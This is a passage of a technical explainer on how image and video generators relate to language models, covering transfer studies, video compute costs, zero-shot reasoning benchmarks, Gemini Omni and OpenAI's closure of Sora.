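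OpenAI also tracks the risk that a model could speed up AI research, but it did not test for this, arguing that an image model cannot write and run code. In April it used the same argument to skip cybersecurity testing for Images 2.0. By September it evidently thought an image model might have dangerous knowledge even if the model could not act on it.

The result is hard to interpret because OpenAI published no scores. A model just under the threshold and a model that got everything wrong would both have passed. A wrong answer can also occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, can't work out the answer while drawing, or writes the correct answer illegibly. Having the models copy out answers they had been given would have helped to separate these causes, but OpenAI reported no such test.

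The working shown in these images also differs from a chatbot's. When a language model writes out its steps, every later token can draw on them, so the steps can improve the answer. If a diffusion process makes the picture, the working and the answer take shape together, and the working may not improve the answer. OpenAI has not said whether the models could reason in text before drawing during the exams.

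*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) asked image generators to write out their reasoning in pictures and graded both the steps and the answers. Text-only language models did significantly better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring highest. Even Qwen3-8B, a small language model, reasoned more consistently than the image generators, although some of the generators matched it on final answers. Grading only the answer, as OpenAI did, can therefore make an image model's reasoning look better than it is. Of two GPT image generators, the one with better image quality also scored higher on every reasoning task, so some apparent reasoning errors were drawing errors.

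OpenAI had tested Images 2.0 differently. Its testers wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged the results. "In limited cases", the expert found the pictures accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI did not say how many. It treated the model as if it were "High" in biology, and kept this precaution for Images 2.5 despite the exam results.

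The two findings are compatible. An infographic mainly has to present known facts correctly, while an exam question may need several steps of reasoning. Experts who review finished infographics also judge the whole product, including anything a chat model or web search added. Their ratings are more relevant to safety, since a novice would use the whole product too, but the exams are a better test of whether the image model itself has the knowledge.

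### What would count as transfer

A model asked to draw as many erasers as 3 − 2 might fail because it can't subtract or because it can't draw exactly one eraser. If it answers "1" in text and draws one eraser when asked for one, but draws four when asked for 3 − 2, then it has both abilities and fails to combine them. A convincing test of transfer has to check the subtraction in text, the drawing of a stated number, and the combined request.

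Testing whether factual knowledge carries over takes a further precaution, because a model that draws a carnation for Mother's Day may have learned the association from captioned pictures, from text, or from both. Researchers therefore invent facts, teach them to the model in only one medium, and test them in the other. If the model learned a fact only from text and can draw it, the knowledge has carried over to images.

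Letting the model write "one eraser" before it draws, as thinking mode does, is useful but shows only a weak form of transfer, because two separate models can do the same, as GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 did in 2023. In the stricter sense, transfer means that what the model learned about language improves its images, or the reverse, without it having to write text or draw a picture as an intermediate step. If this worked well, a company could improve its pictures just by training a better language model, and could teach a language model about the world by training it to draw.

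### From understanding to drawing

Niu and colleagues built such tests in 2025 for four open models: Janus-Pro, BLIP3-o, Qwen-Image and BAGEL. The arithmetic test has 300 prompts at three levels of difficulty, with one to three operations each. The other test uses arbitrary rules. For example, a prompt states that the letter A stands for 1 and that 1 stands for a cat, then asks for the animal that A represents. These prompts come in pairs with the same rules but different correct answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right. To score a picture, a vision-language model describes it, then compares the description with the correct answer without looking at the picture again.

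| Model | Arithmetic, one step | Arithmetic, three steps | Rules, one step | Rules, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BAGEL | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Without written reasoning, the models scored zero, while choosing at random between the two possible objects would get about a quarter of the pairs right. This suggests that the models drew much the same thing for both prompts. Niu and colleagues conclude that the generators match keywords to pictures without using the logic that connects the keywords. When BAGEL wrote its reasoning first, its average score across all the tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.51. BAGEL could therefore solve many of these problems and draw the solutions with the same weights, but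 only after it had written the solutions down.

The researchers then tried to make the written reasoning unnecessary. BAGEL produced pictures with written reasoning and itself judged which were correct. The researchers deleted the reasoning and trained the model on 5,000 of the remaining prompt-picture pairs. After training on one-step sums, its score without reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on one-step sums and from 0.04 to 0.16 on three-step sums, which it had not practised. These scores are still only about half of what BAGEL achieves by writing first.

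Training directly on three-step rules failed completely. The model learned to draw the same one of the two objects every time, which looked like progress during training because it was right half the time. Starting with one-step rules and gradually making them harder worked much better, and three-step accuracy reached 0.27.

To test whether models can use learned facts when drawing, Niu and colleagues made up characters such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They taught the profiles to the language part of each model, checked that it had learned them, and asked for pictures. When the request gave a character's name, BLIP3-o drew the right person, fruit or flower 20% of the time, the best result without written reasoning. BAGEL was right 10% of the time, or 63% when it wrote the fact down first. Requests that described a character's attributes and asked for a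 portrait were much harder, and written reasoning raised BAGEL's score only from 0% to 15%. Language models have the same weakness in text, where one that learns "A is B" often can't answer that B is A. No image network could fix this, because the model fails to recall the fact at all.

### Answering the same question twice

Another way to measure the gap is to have one model answer the same question in words and in a picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that can be asked both ways, such as *Who is he?* for words and *Generate an image of him* for a picture. GPT-5-mini marked each answer right or wrong and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the four types of question.

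| Model | Knowledge, in words | Knowledge, in pictures | Reasoning, in words | Reasoning, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 5.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev (pictures only) | – | 57.1 | – | 4.9 |
| Qwen-Image (pictures only) | – | 57.8 | – | 4.6 |

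BAGEL drew about as many correct answers as FLUX.1-dev, which cannot write, so being able to write gave BAGEL no visible advantage. The two commercial models did far better on reasoning, with 30.5% and 56.1% compared with about 5%, which is the best evidence in these results that a strong language model can improve pictures. But nobody outside the companies knows whether those models reason in text before they draw. The GPT figures also combine two models, because GPT-Image-1 returns only pictures and GPT-5-mini supplied the written answers.

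Wang and colleagues also compute a gap score from 0 to 100. They estimate each model's ability with words, its ability with pictures, and the difficulty of each kind of task. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% if they are equal and 73% if ability is one unit higher. This keeps hard questions, which a model fails in both media, from counting fully as evidence of a gap. GPT-Image-1 had the smallest gap, 50.6, and OmniGen2 the largest, 89.5.

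The score doesn't measure quality, because a weak model can have a small gap by failing in both media. Wang and colleagues found that the gap first widens and then narrows as models improve. The gap can also be large when a model's averages in the two media are similar. On counting questions, a model called OneCAT got 9% right in words and 10% in pictures, but only 3% in both, so it mostly got different questions right in each.

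They also edited the knowledge of BAGEL, OmniGen2 and an open model called Show-o by training them on false labels, such as *rice cooker* for a microwave oven, in either words or pictures. Training in one form changed a model's output in that form a great deal but hardly changed its output in the other. Teaching Show-o a change in words took a few thousand training steps, but teaching it to draw the change took much longer. The experiment used only about a hundred facts, a fifth of them held back for testing, but its result agrees with that of Niu and colleagues.

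In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open unified models answer 2,164 questions from nine existing text exams, including ones in mathematics and programming. Each model answered in text and then by generating an image of the answer in white writing on a black background, a method much like the one OpenAI later used. They also gave each model correct answers to draw, a control that OpenAI did not report. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored the results.

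BAGEL scored 77% for correctness in text, 0.2% in pictures and 11% in the control. The other unified models also scored under 1.3% in pictures. Jiang and colleagues argue that poor lettering can't explain this, since the models' scores on the control barely correlate with their scores on the questions. This argument is weak because almost every score is close to zero, which leaves too little variation for a correlation to appear. A model that can copy only 11% of answers also can't be expected to write many of its own.

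Qwen-Image provides better evidence. Its correctness was 48% when it copied given answers and 7% when it answered the questions itself. Lettering errors can't explain that gap, although Qwen-Image's language model writes nothing before the image network starts. The published averages are also misleading because they combine correctness with completeness and legibility. A model can score above 20% by drawing neat, legible answers that are wrong.

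### From drawing to understanding

Two papers from October 2026 examine the opposite direction. Pictures contain a lot of information that nobody writes down, so a model that learns to generate them might learn things it could not learn from text alone.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, invented 350 facts and taught them to three models only through pictures, with about 25 pictures of each fact in different settings. For example, they paired the prompt *Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey* with a picture of a jersey bearing the number 10, and no caption mentioned the number. After training, they asked the models in text what number is on Arvenbrock's jersey. The models were BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 (a newer open model that works on pixels directly) and GLM-Omni, an in-house model of the Chinese company Z.AI.

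| Model | Draws the fact | States it in text | States it after mixed training | States it after drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

After training on pictures alone, only SenseNova-U1 beat the 16% that guessing would get in text, and not by much. It drew the right number on 88% of the jerseys but could not name any of the numbers. It picked the larger of two invented countries 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But BAGEL scored 24% on the same questions, which is even further from 50%, so a deviation of this size is not firm evidence that anything transferred.

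For the third column of results, Li and colleagues gave each model extra examples about half of the facts. In each example the model drew the object, looked at its drawing and answered a question about it. The researchers then tested the other half, which the models had seen only in pictures. (The first two columns seem to cover all 350 facts, so they are not exactly comparable with the third.) SenseNova-U1 now gave the right shape for 84% of invented badges, where guessing would get 20%, and GLM-Omni got 64%. This meets the strict definition of transfer, because the models stated facts they had never seen in text. But none of the three models could state a jersey number or a book title, even though SenseNova-U1 had earlier drawn 78% of the titles correctly.

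The drawing practice itself seems to matter. When Li and colleagues kept the extra examples but stopped training GLM-Omni on the pictures in them, its score fell from 27% to 14%. Letting the models draw before answering helped all three further, and GLM-Omni then got 36% of the jersey numbers right. BAGEL similarly draws better after writing. In both cases, information transfers more easily between text and images when the model first produces it in the medium in which it learned it.

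Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, report a more positive result, but for a different kind of transfer. Many unified models encode a picture twice, once compactly for answering questions and once in detail for drawing. Ru and colleagues measured how strongly each encoding reacts to a small change, such as in an object's colour or position, using 2,084 pairs of pictures. For comparison, they altered the same region by a similar amount without changing its meaning. The encoding for drawing was more sensitive in all six models and for all four kinds of change. Shuffling blocks of the picture always reduced this advantage, so it depends partly on information about where things are.

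They then gave the question-answering side access to the detailed encoding by letting the language model's text tokens draw on a compressed version of it through cross-attention. With this access, BAGEL averaged 59.6% on five tests of detailed visual understanding, compared with 53.6% after ordinary training on the same question data. Two other models, Janus-Pro and Lance, gained 3.6 and 3.9 points.

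The gains are consistent across all 15 combinations of model and test, but they do not show that learning to generate images improves a model's understanding of them. The detailed encoding contains information that the compact one discards, and a model given more detail can answer more questions about an image. The new version also had extra components that the ordinary version lacked. Ru and colleagues had first trained these on a million pictures, and part of the improvement may come from that training.

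### Which results hold for newer models

Most of the worst scores come from small open models released in 2024 and 2025. Jiang and colleagues left out commercial models because they wanted to relate failures to known designs, so the near-total failure to write an answer in a picture is a finding about the models they tested. OpenAI could hardly have given exams to a generator that wrote that badly. Wang and colleagues did include commercial systems, and their results suggest that the gap in reasoning shrinks considerably as models improve. But GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image are from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them.

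The benefit of reasoning before drawing has held up better. It appears in BAGEL and in the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, although a gain of 7 points on a broad test is much smaller than BAGEL's improvement on the arithmetic and rule problems, which researchers designed to require reasoning. *IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models in conversations of two to six turns that mixed questions with requests for pictures. The pictures got worse as the conversations went on, and in one example the model kept answering questions about images correctly while its own images deteriorated. The decline was smaller when the model summarised the request and wrote a plan before each picture.

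It is unclear whether facts cross between text and images inside the largest commercial models without being written down. Finding out requires training a model on invented facts in one medium, which outsiders can't do with Gemini or ChatGPT Images because they don't have the weights. OpenAI's developer guide describes a setting for how much the image model plans before rendering, which allows a partial test. Anyone can send the same arithmetic prompts at the lowest and highest settings and count the erasers in the images. If the results were equally good, the image model would either have absorbed the reasoning, as BAGEL partly did after training, or still be doing some hidden planning at the lowest setting.

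## Video generators and their relation to language models

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures, and a video generator must keep them all consistent. Most video generators are diffusion models built from the same basic parts as image generators, several of which come from language models. GPT-3 showed that a language model could perform a task it was never trained for, given only a description. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that video models were close to doing the same for vision. Other groups have since tested that claim.

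### From frames to patches

Video generators treat a clip as a single block with height, width and time, and remove noise from the whole block together. If an image generator made the video one frame at a time, a cup that is blue in one frame might turn green in the next.

Video generators first compress the video. A video autoencoder commonly shrinks each frame's height and width eightfold, as an image autoencoder does. Because neighbouring frames are nearly alike, it also compresses the video in time, by a factor of four in many open designs. It typically encodes the opening frame by itself and then each later group of four frames as one. This makes a photograph equivalent to a one-frame video, so developers can train on photographs and clips together.

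A ten-second clip at 1280 × 720 pixels has 241 frames, counting the opening one, and holds 666 million numbers uncompressed. The autoencoder turns it into 1 + 240/4 = 61 latent frames of 160 × 90 positions, with 16 numbers at each position, or about 14 million numbers in all. The generator groups the positions into patches of 2 × 2, which gives 80 × 45 = 3,600 patches per latent frame and 3,600 × 61 = 219,600 for the clip. Except in the opening frame, each patch covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels for a sixth of a second. If a ball rolls through that square, the patch's vector has to describe the movement as well as the ball.

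A transformer then processes the patches as tokens. William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the diffusion transformer for still images in 2022. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer and found that the pictures improved steadily as they gave the network more computation. Peebles later helped lead the work on OpenAI's Sora, which applied the design to video in 2024. When attention covers the whole clip, a patch of the cup in the ninth second can use information from the cup in the first second, which helps the cup stay blue.

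In each pass, the network estimates the noise in all 61 latent frames, so it generates the last second of video at the same time as the first. If the user supplies a photograph as the opening frame, the software can hold that frame fixed while the network generates the rest.

Many recent generators also produce sound. A second autoencoder compresses the soundtrack into a sequence much shorter than the video's, since sound has no height or width. The network denoises the two sequences together, with attention between them. It can then use the patches where a bat meets a ball to generate the sound of the hit, and use speech to generate the movement of a speaker's lips. A separate model could add sound to a finished video, but it would have to fit the speech to lip movements that were already fixed.

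### Why video is expensive

The table uses the compression described above, and the clips are 1280 × 720 pixels at 24 frames a second. The last column is the number of token pairs that attention compares in one layer if every token can attend to every other.

| Output | Tokens | Pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 5-second clip | 111,600 | 12 billion |
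| 10-second clip | 219,600 | 48 billion |
| 15-second clip | 327,600 | 107 billion |

A ten-second clip has 54 times as many tokens as the picture and about 2,900 times as many pairs of tokens. The work of attention grows with the number of pairs, but the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a pass takes between 54 and about 2,900 times as much compute as it does for the picture. With 40 denoising steps and guidance, the generator needs 80 such passes.

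Doubling the length of a clip nearly quadruples the number of patch pairs that attention compares, which is a major reason most generators stop at 5 to 15 seconds. Developers can reduce the computation by limiting attention to nearby patches, by training the network to finish in fewer steps, or by generating at low resolution and enlarging the result. They can also make a long video in pieces, each continuing from the end of the last, but a detail that has left the picture may then come back changed.

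Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* gives a maximum of 57,920 output tokens and ten seconds of video at 720p, or 5,792 tokens a second, about a quarter of the figure in the table. Google may compress video more heavily than the open designs do, or it may count tokens for billing differently from the model. Even at this rate, ten seconds of video takes as many tokens as more than 40,000 words of English.

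### What came from language models

OpenAI's 2024 report on the first Sora compared the model's patches to a language model's tokens. Sora, a diffusion transformer, improved markedly with more training computation. OpenAI also reused two techniques from DALL·E 3: training on detailed synthetic captions and using GPT to expand short prompts.

The training task, estimating noise, does not come from language models, and a plain diffusion transformer cannot write a reply.

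Some video models, such as Emu3, are closer to language models because they predict video tokens in order. Others combine prediction in order with denoising by generating a clip in short chunks, each denoised based on the earlier ones. One of these, ProAR, also predicts a goal frame alongside each chunk, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). These models can keep extending a clip much as a chatbot keeps writing.

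### The comparison with GPT-3

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that language and video models share what mattered in GPT-3: a very large network, data from the web, and training to generate that data. Before GPT-3, developers built separate models for translation and summarisation. Computer vision still largely works this way, with separate models for finding edges and outlining objects. Wiedemer and colleagues proposed that one video model could replace most of these specialised vision models, and wrote of a possible "GPT-3 moment for vision".

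The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture as the opening frame and an instruction, without any further training, and looked at the eight-second clip it produced. For edge detection, they told it to turn all edges into black outlines while the objects faded away. They tried 62 such tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves.

| Task | Share of 12 attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 1.00 |
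| Have two robot hands open a jar | 1.00 |
| Turn a photograph into its edges | 0.92 |
| Get a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool | 0.92 |
| Fill in a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 0.67 |
| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 0.33 |
| Show each step of rolling a burrito | 0.25 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to the cheese | 0.17 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 0.08 |
| Colour a black-and-white picture | 0.08 |

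Wiedemer and colleagues take any success as a sign that the model has an ability, so one success in 12 attempts (0.08) is enough. They take a success rate near 1 as a sign that the ability is reliable. Counting a single success is reasonable for sorting bubbles, which a model would rarely do correctly by chance, but it is a generous standard for a general-purpose tool.

They also measured seven tasks more strictly, using over 17,000 clips in total, and compared Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2. In mazes of 5 × 5 cells, Veo 3 found a legal path in 78% of cases and Veo 2 in 14%. A maze counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If all the mazes were equally hard, a single attempt would have succeeded only about 14% of the time for Veo 3 (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78) and 1.5% for Veo 2, which is still a large improvement.

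Allowing ten attempts also inflates scores on a counting test, in which the model had to line up one to nine animals in a row. Veo 3 reached up to 93%. Guessing a number from one to nine would succeed 69% of the time, by the formula Wiedemer and colleagues give for chance, and Veo 2 did about that well.

Veo 3 had a consistent bias in some tasks. In visual analogies (A is to B as C is to what?), it handled changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When it had to complete symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for shapes and 64 points for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

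Specialised models still beat Veo 3 on many tasks. On edge detection, for example, Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best specialised model scored 0.90. Wiedemer and colleagues reply that GPT-3 also lost to specialised models on many tests, and that Veo 3 resembles a language model that has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. This is a fair reply, but it means that low scores alone could hardly count against the comparison. GPT-3 was important because later models built in the same way kept improving across tasks.

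OpenAI said in September 2025 that Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

### When the language model does the thinking

A language model may rewrite a video prompt, as it does an image prompt, and may solve the problem before the video model starts. Google's developer service for Veo used such a rewriter, and Wiedemer and colleagues say the Sudoku solutions probably came from it. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone.

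*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared Sora 2 with three chatbots of the time on a wider range of problems. For the visual puzzles, Sora 2 was given a picture of the problem and had to draw the solution. For the text problems, it wrote its working on screen and spoke the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Sora 2 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
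|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging points, lines and shapes by eye | 40.2 | 29.7 | 35.1 | 26.5 |
| Mazes | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Completing symmetrical patterns | 81.9 | 98.5 | 80.1 | 94.9 |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K), spoken answer | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024), spoken answer | 46.7 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 |

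The maths scores are surprising for a video model. One possible explanation was that Sora 2 had seen the questions in training. Tong and colleagues ruled this out by writing new problems with different numbers, on which it did about as well. They then examined 115 clips in which both the written and the spoken answer were right. The written working was completely correct in only 14% of them and unreadable or illogical in 43%, so the answers probably came from somewhere other than the working shown.

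Only OpenAI could switch off Sora 2's prompt rewriter, so Tong and colleagues ran the experiment on Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which has a setting to turn its rewriter on or off. With the rewriter on, the final frame showed the right answer to 78.4% of the GSM8K problems and 74.1% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With it off, both scores fell to zero. In one published example, the rewriter had turned the problem into clear solution steps for the video model to show.

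The zero on MMLU is odd, however, because guessing among its four options would score about 25%. Without the rewriter, Wan 2.5 evidently failed to put any usable answer on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that Wan 2.5 needed the language model's script, but not whether it was unable to solve the problems or only unable to write the answers.

The explanation does not cover the mazes or the puzzles that Sora 2 solved by drawing lines. The chatbots scored zero on the mazes, so a language model is unlikely to have supplied the path. A video model itself seems to contribute most when the answer is easier to draw than to describe.

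### Tests of reliability

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, concluded that Veo 3 and its rivals were "not yet reliable" as reasoners by themselves. They collected 59 problems in 12 categories, from rotating objects to reading charts, had six models each make six clips per problem, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the clips from 0 to 4. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

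The separate scores show where the models failed. Kling-v1, an older model, scored highest for visual stability, at 2.43, but only 0.01 for following the instructions. Its clips were steady but had almost nothing to do with the problem. No model scored above 0.59 for following instructions. Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches but went wrong on long ones, and when it had to handle a particular cucumber, it produced a new one. The sample is small, and one language model did all the scoring. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used problems with checkable answers instead and also found that performance varied strongly between kinds of reasoning.

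A generated video can reach the correct final frame through a wrong process. If a clip shows a tangled rope and then an untied one, the model may have shown the knot being untied or may have replaced the rope. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* reports that in a follow-up to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, answers could become more accurate while the intermediate frames stayed inconsistent or invented.

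*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores both how far a generated clip gets towards a goal and how well it follows the rules along the way. Its 27 tasks include mazes, untying knots and the Tower of Hanoi, and each starts from a realistic picture. The mark for following the rules is an average over a checklist, on which a rule broken x times scores 1/(x + 1). For example, a clip that keeps three of four rules and breaks the fourth twice gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3)/4 = 0.83. The final score is the product of the two marks, so a clip in which nothing moves scores little even though it breaks no rules.

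| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 51.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 44.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.7 | 35.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 |

These absolute scores are a poor measure of how close video models are to general ability. He and colleagues accepted a task only if at least one leading model solved an easy sample and at least one failed, so the overall scores could not be near 0 or 100. The models' ranking is more informative, although the automatic judge agreed with human preferences in only 73% of comparisons.

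Describing the solution in the prompt as explicitly as possible raised some scores, but only slightly. The models therefore had trouble not just finding the answer but also carrying out a procedure they had been given. Wan 2.5's success in maths, by contrast, depended on the script, because writing a given number on the screen is easier than moving a car through a maze without crossing a wall.

He and colleagues also compared three models before and after other researchers trained them further on a million synthetic puzzles in an abstract style. Wan 2.2 improved most, from 21.5 to 41.2 overall. It gained 40.5 points on tasks with the same structure as the training puzzles and 6.2 on tasks with a different structure, where Wan 2.1 got slightly worse. Training for a task works, as it did for language models before GPT-3, but it mostly improves performance on tasks similar to those in the training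 data.

GPT-3 could also learn from a few examples in its prompt, but the evidence that video models can do this is thin. Tong and colleagues gave Sora 2 the 1,000 grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's training set, either with all their worked examples or with only one. It coloured at least 65% of the answer area correctly in 130 puzzles when given all the examples, and in 95 when given one. Even with all the examples, it got 35% or less in 743 puzzles. The title of *Video models are in-context learners* (November 2026) attributes the ability to video models in general.

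### Frames are not steps of reasoning

Wiedemer and colleagues compared the frames of a generated video to the steps a chatbot writes out when solving a problem, and called the sequence a "chain of frames". In a video of a mouse moving through a maze, each frame would build on the one before, as each line of a calculation does. If that were right, video would give a model a way to reason about space that text does not.

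But a diffusion transformer doesn't make the frames in order. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that solutions in such models develop over the denoising steps, in all frames at once. In the early steps there are often several candidate solutions, such as different routes, and the model mostly settles on one in the middle steps. The frames in which the mouse walks the route therefore show a choice that the model has already made.

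A chatbot can correct a wrong line later in its answer. He and colleagues tested whether video generators can also correct mistakes during denoising. They decoded the unfinished videos of four open models after 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 steps and compared the solution visible at each point with the one at the next. The picture was often unreadable at first, and then the solution mostly stayed the same. Between steps 10 and 20, it changed from one wrong answer to another in 24.8% of cases and from wrong to right in none. Corrections did not exceed 1% at any stage.

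A video generator can do better on a puzzle if it makes several attempts, each from new noise. On one kind of puzzle, Tong and colleagues had Sora 2 make five clips and took the most common answer, which raised its accuracy from 68% to 90%. Taking the most common of several answers also makes language models more accurate. Making five clips costs five times as much as making one, and video is already expensive to generate.

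The comparison with GPT-3 therefore holds best for perception and editing, where one model handles dozens of tasks from a description and a wrong result is usually easy to see. It is weaker for reasoning, because much of the reasoning in the published experiments came from a language model or from task-specific training. The models have improved since Veo 2, and the tests do not rule out further progress.

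### Gemini Omni

Google has since connected video with its language models more directly. In May 2026 it released Gemini Omni Flash, which *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes as able to "create anything from any input — starting with video". A user can supply text, pictures, video and sound, then change the result with further instructions. Google promised that the Omni models would later produce standalone pictures and sound. To show that the model draws on Gemini's knowledge, Google published a prompt for a clip of 26 objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, shown for about nine frames each, and another for a clay animation that explains protein folding.

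The version that Google opened to developers at the end of June was more limited, with no sound input and clips of up to ten seconds at 720p. Version 1.1, announced in August in Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, could continue an existing clip from where it left off and offered resolutions from 360p to 4K. According to Google's announcement, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), version 1.2 followed on 5 November with clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% lower price. Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) adds that the new version follows reference pictures more closely and produces more natural speech. According to the software directory TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), users can extend a clip in stages to 30 seconds, and 1080p and 4K video is upscaled. The listing also gives a rate of 5,792 tokens per second of 720p video,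 the same as in June.

Google DeepMind says little in the model card about how Omni makes its frames. The card describes it as "a transformer-based model" with native support for text, vision, video and audio inputs. That description would fit a diffusion transformer, a model that predicts video tokens in order, or a transformer that plans the clip and passes the plan to a diffusion decoder. Google has not said which design it uses, how large the model is, or whether Omni developed from Gemini, Veo or both. The card's statement that Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models" could describe one network or two connected ones.

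Google Cloud's specification for Omni describes "video output alongside text responses in a single model". Taken literally, this would mean Omni passes the same-model test, but "model" may only mean that developers send their requests to one address. The specification also lists settings for temperature and top-p, which control how freely a language model chooses among likely tokens. A plain diffusion model doesn't choose among tokens, so some part of Omni must do so. That could be the part that writes the text replies, however, and the settings may be standard for every Gemini model.

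Independent comparisons put Omni close to the top of video generators, without a clear lead. If the connection with Gemini made a large difference, Omni might be expected to lead at following complicated requests. *OmniVBench* (2026) tests how well models make a video from reference material, such as pictures of a character or an example of a camera movement. Omni scored 70.76, Seedance 2.0 70.91 and the newer Seedance 2.5 72.68, though Omni was ahead by about a point in the narrative category. In *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), where the video has to pass through given pictures, Omni had the best picture quality and the best match between sound and image, but it kept to the given pictures much less faithfully than Seedance 2.0, with 0.48 against 0.81. Neither benchmark tests the sort of knowledge that Google advertises, so the results don't show whether Gemini contributes it. Google lists complex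 motion, accurate lettering and consistency across edits as weaknesses of the first version.

### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, including the app, the website and the service for developers. The app had appeared only six months earlier and had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it made the decision "as we focus and compute demand grows". Axios reports that Sora used a lot of computation while all the leading AI companies were short of it. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. A licensing agreement with Disney lapsed when the product was discontinued.

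Image generation stayed in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 the following month. Image generation had already been part of the chatbot, whereas Sora was a separate model with its own social network, so OpenAI could close Sora without changing the chatbot when computation ran short.

The token counts help explain the choice. In the open designs, a ten-second clip takes as many tokens as 54 pictures, and each pass through the model takes more than 54 times as much computation. That difference matters to a company that has to divide its chips between a coding assistant and a video app, however the video model is related to the language model. The closure is therefore mainly evidence about cost and demand, and only indirectly about architecture.

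OpenAI said that the Sora researchers would now work on "world simulation research to advance robotics", which is further removed from chatbots. A world simulator predicts how a scene will develop, so that a robot can try out a movement in simulation before making it. Much of what a video generator learns is useful for this, including how objects fall and which objects hide others from view. But the simulator has to take the robot's intended movement as input and predict its likely consequences, and a sentence from a user is only one possible way to start.

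## Making and editing pictures by description

The image generator that OpenAI kept in ChatGPT when it closed Sora can also edit pictures. A user can upload a photograph, type a change, look at the result and type a correction. Generators pass the interface test most clearly in this conversational editing, because people use them much as they use a chatbot. The user describes a change instead of carrying it out, and some changes are much easier to describe than others.

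### One photograph, three ways of working

Suppose someone has a July photograph of two people in front of a house with a tree and a lawn, and wants it to look like late autumn.

To turn a summer photo into a late-autumn one in an image editor such as Photoshop, a person works region by region. They select the leaves, separate them from grass of nearly the same green, save the selection as a mask and shift its colour towards orange. Trees have fewer leaves in late autumn, so the person also paints sky and branches over some of the foliage. They scatter leaves on the lawn, make the light warmer and lengthen the shadows, because the sun is lower in November. Anyone in a T-shirt needs warmer clothes. All this takes practice with masks, layers and brushes, as well as an idea of what autumn looks like. But every pixel outside the masks stays exactly as it was, and the person can change one layer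 later without disturbing the others.

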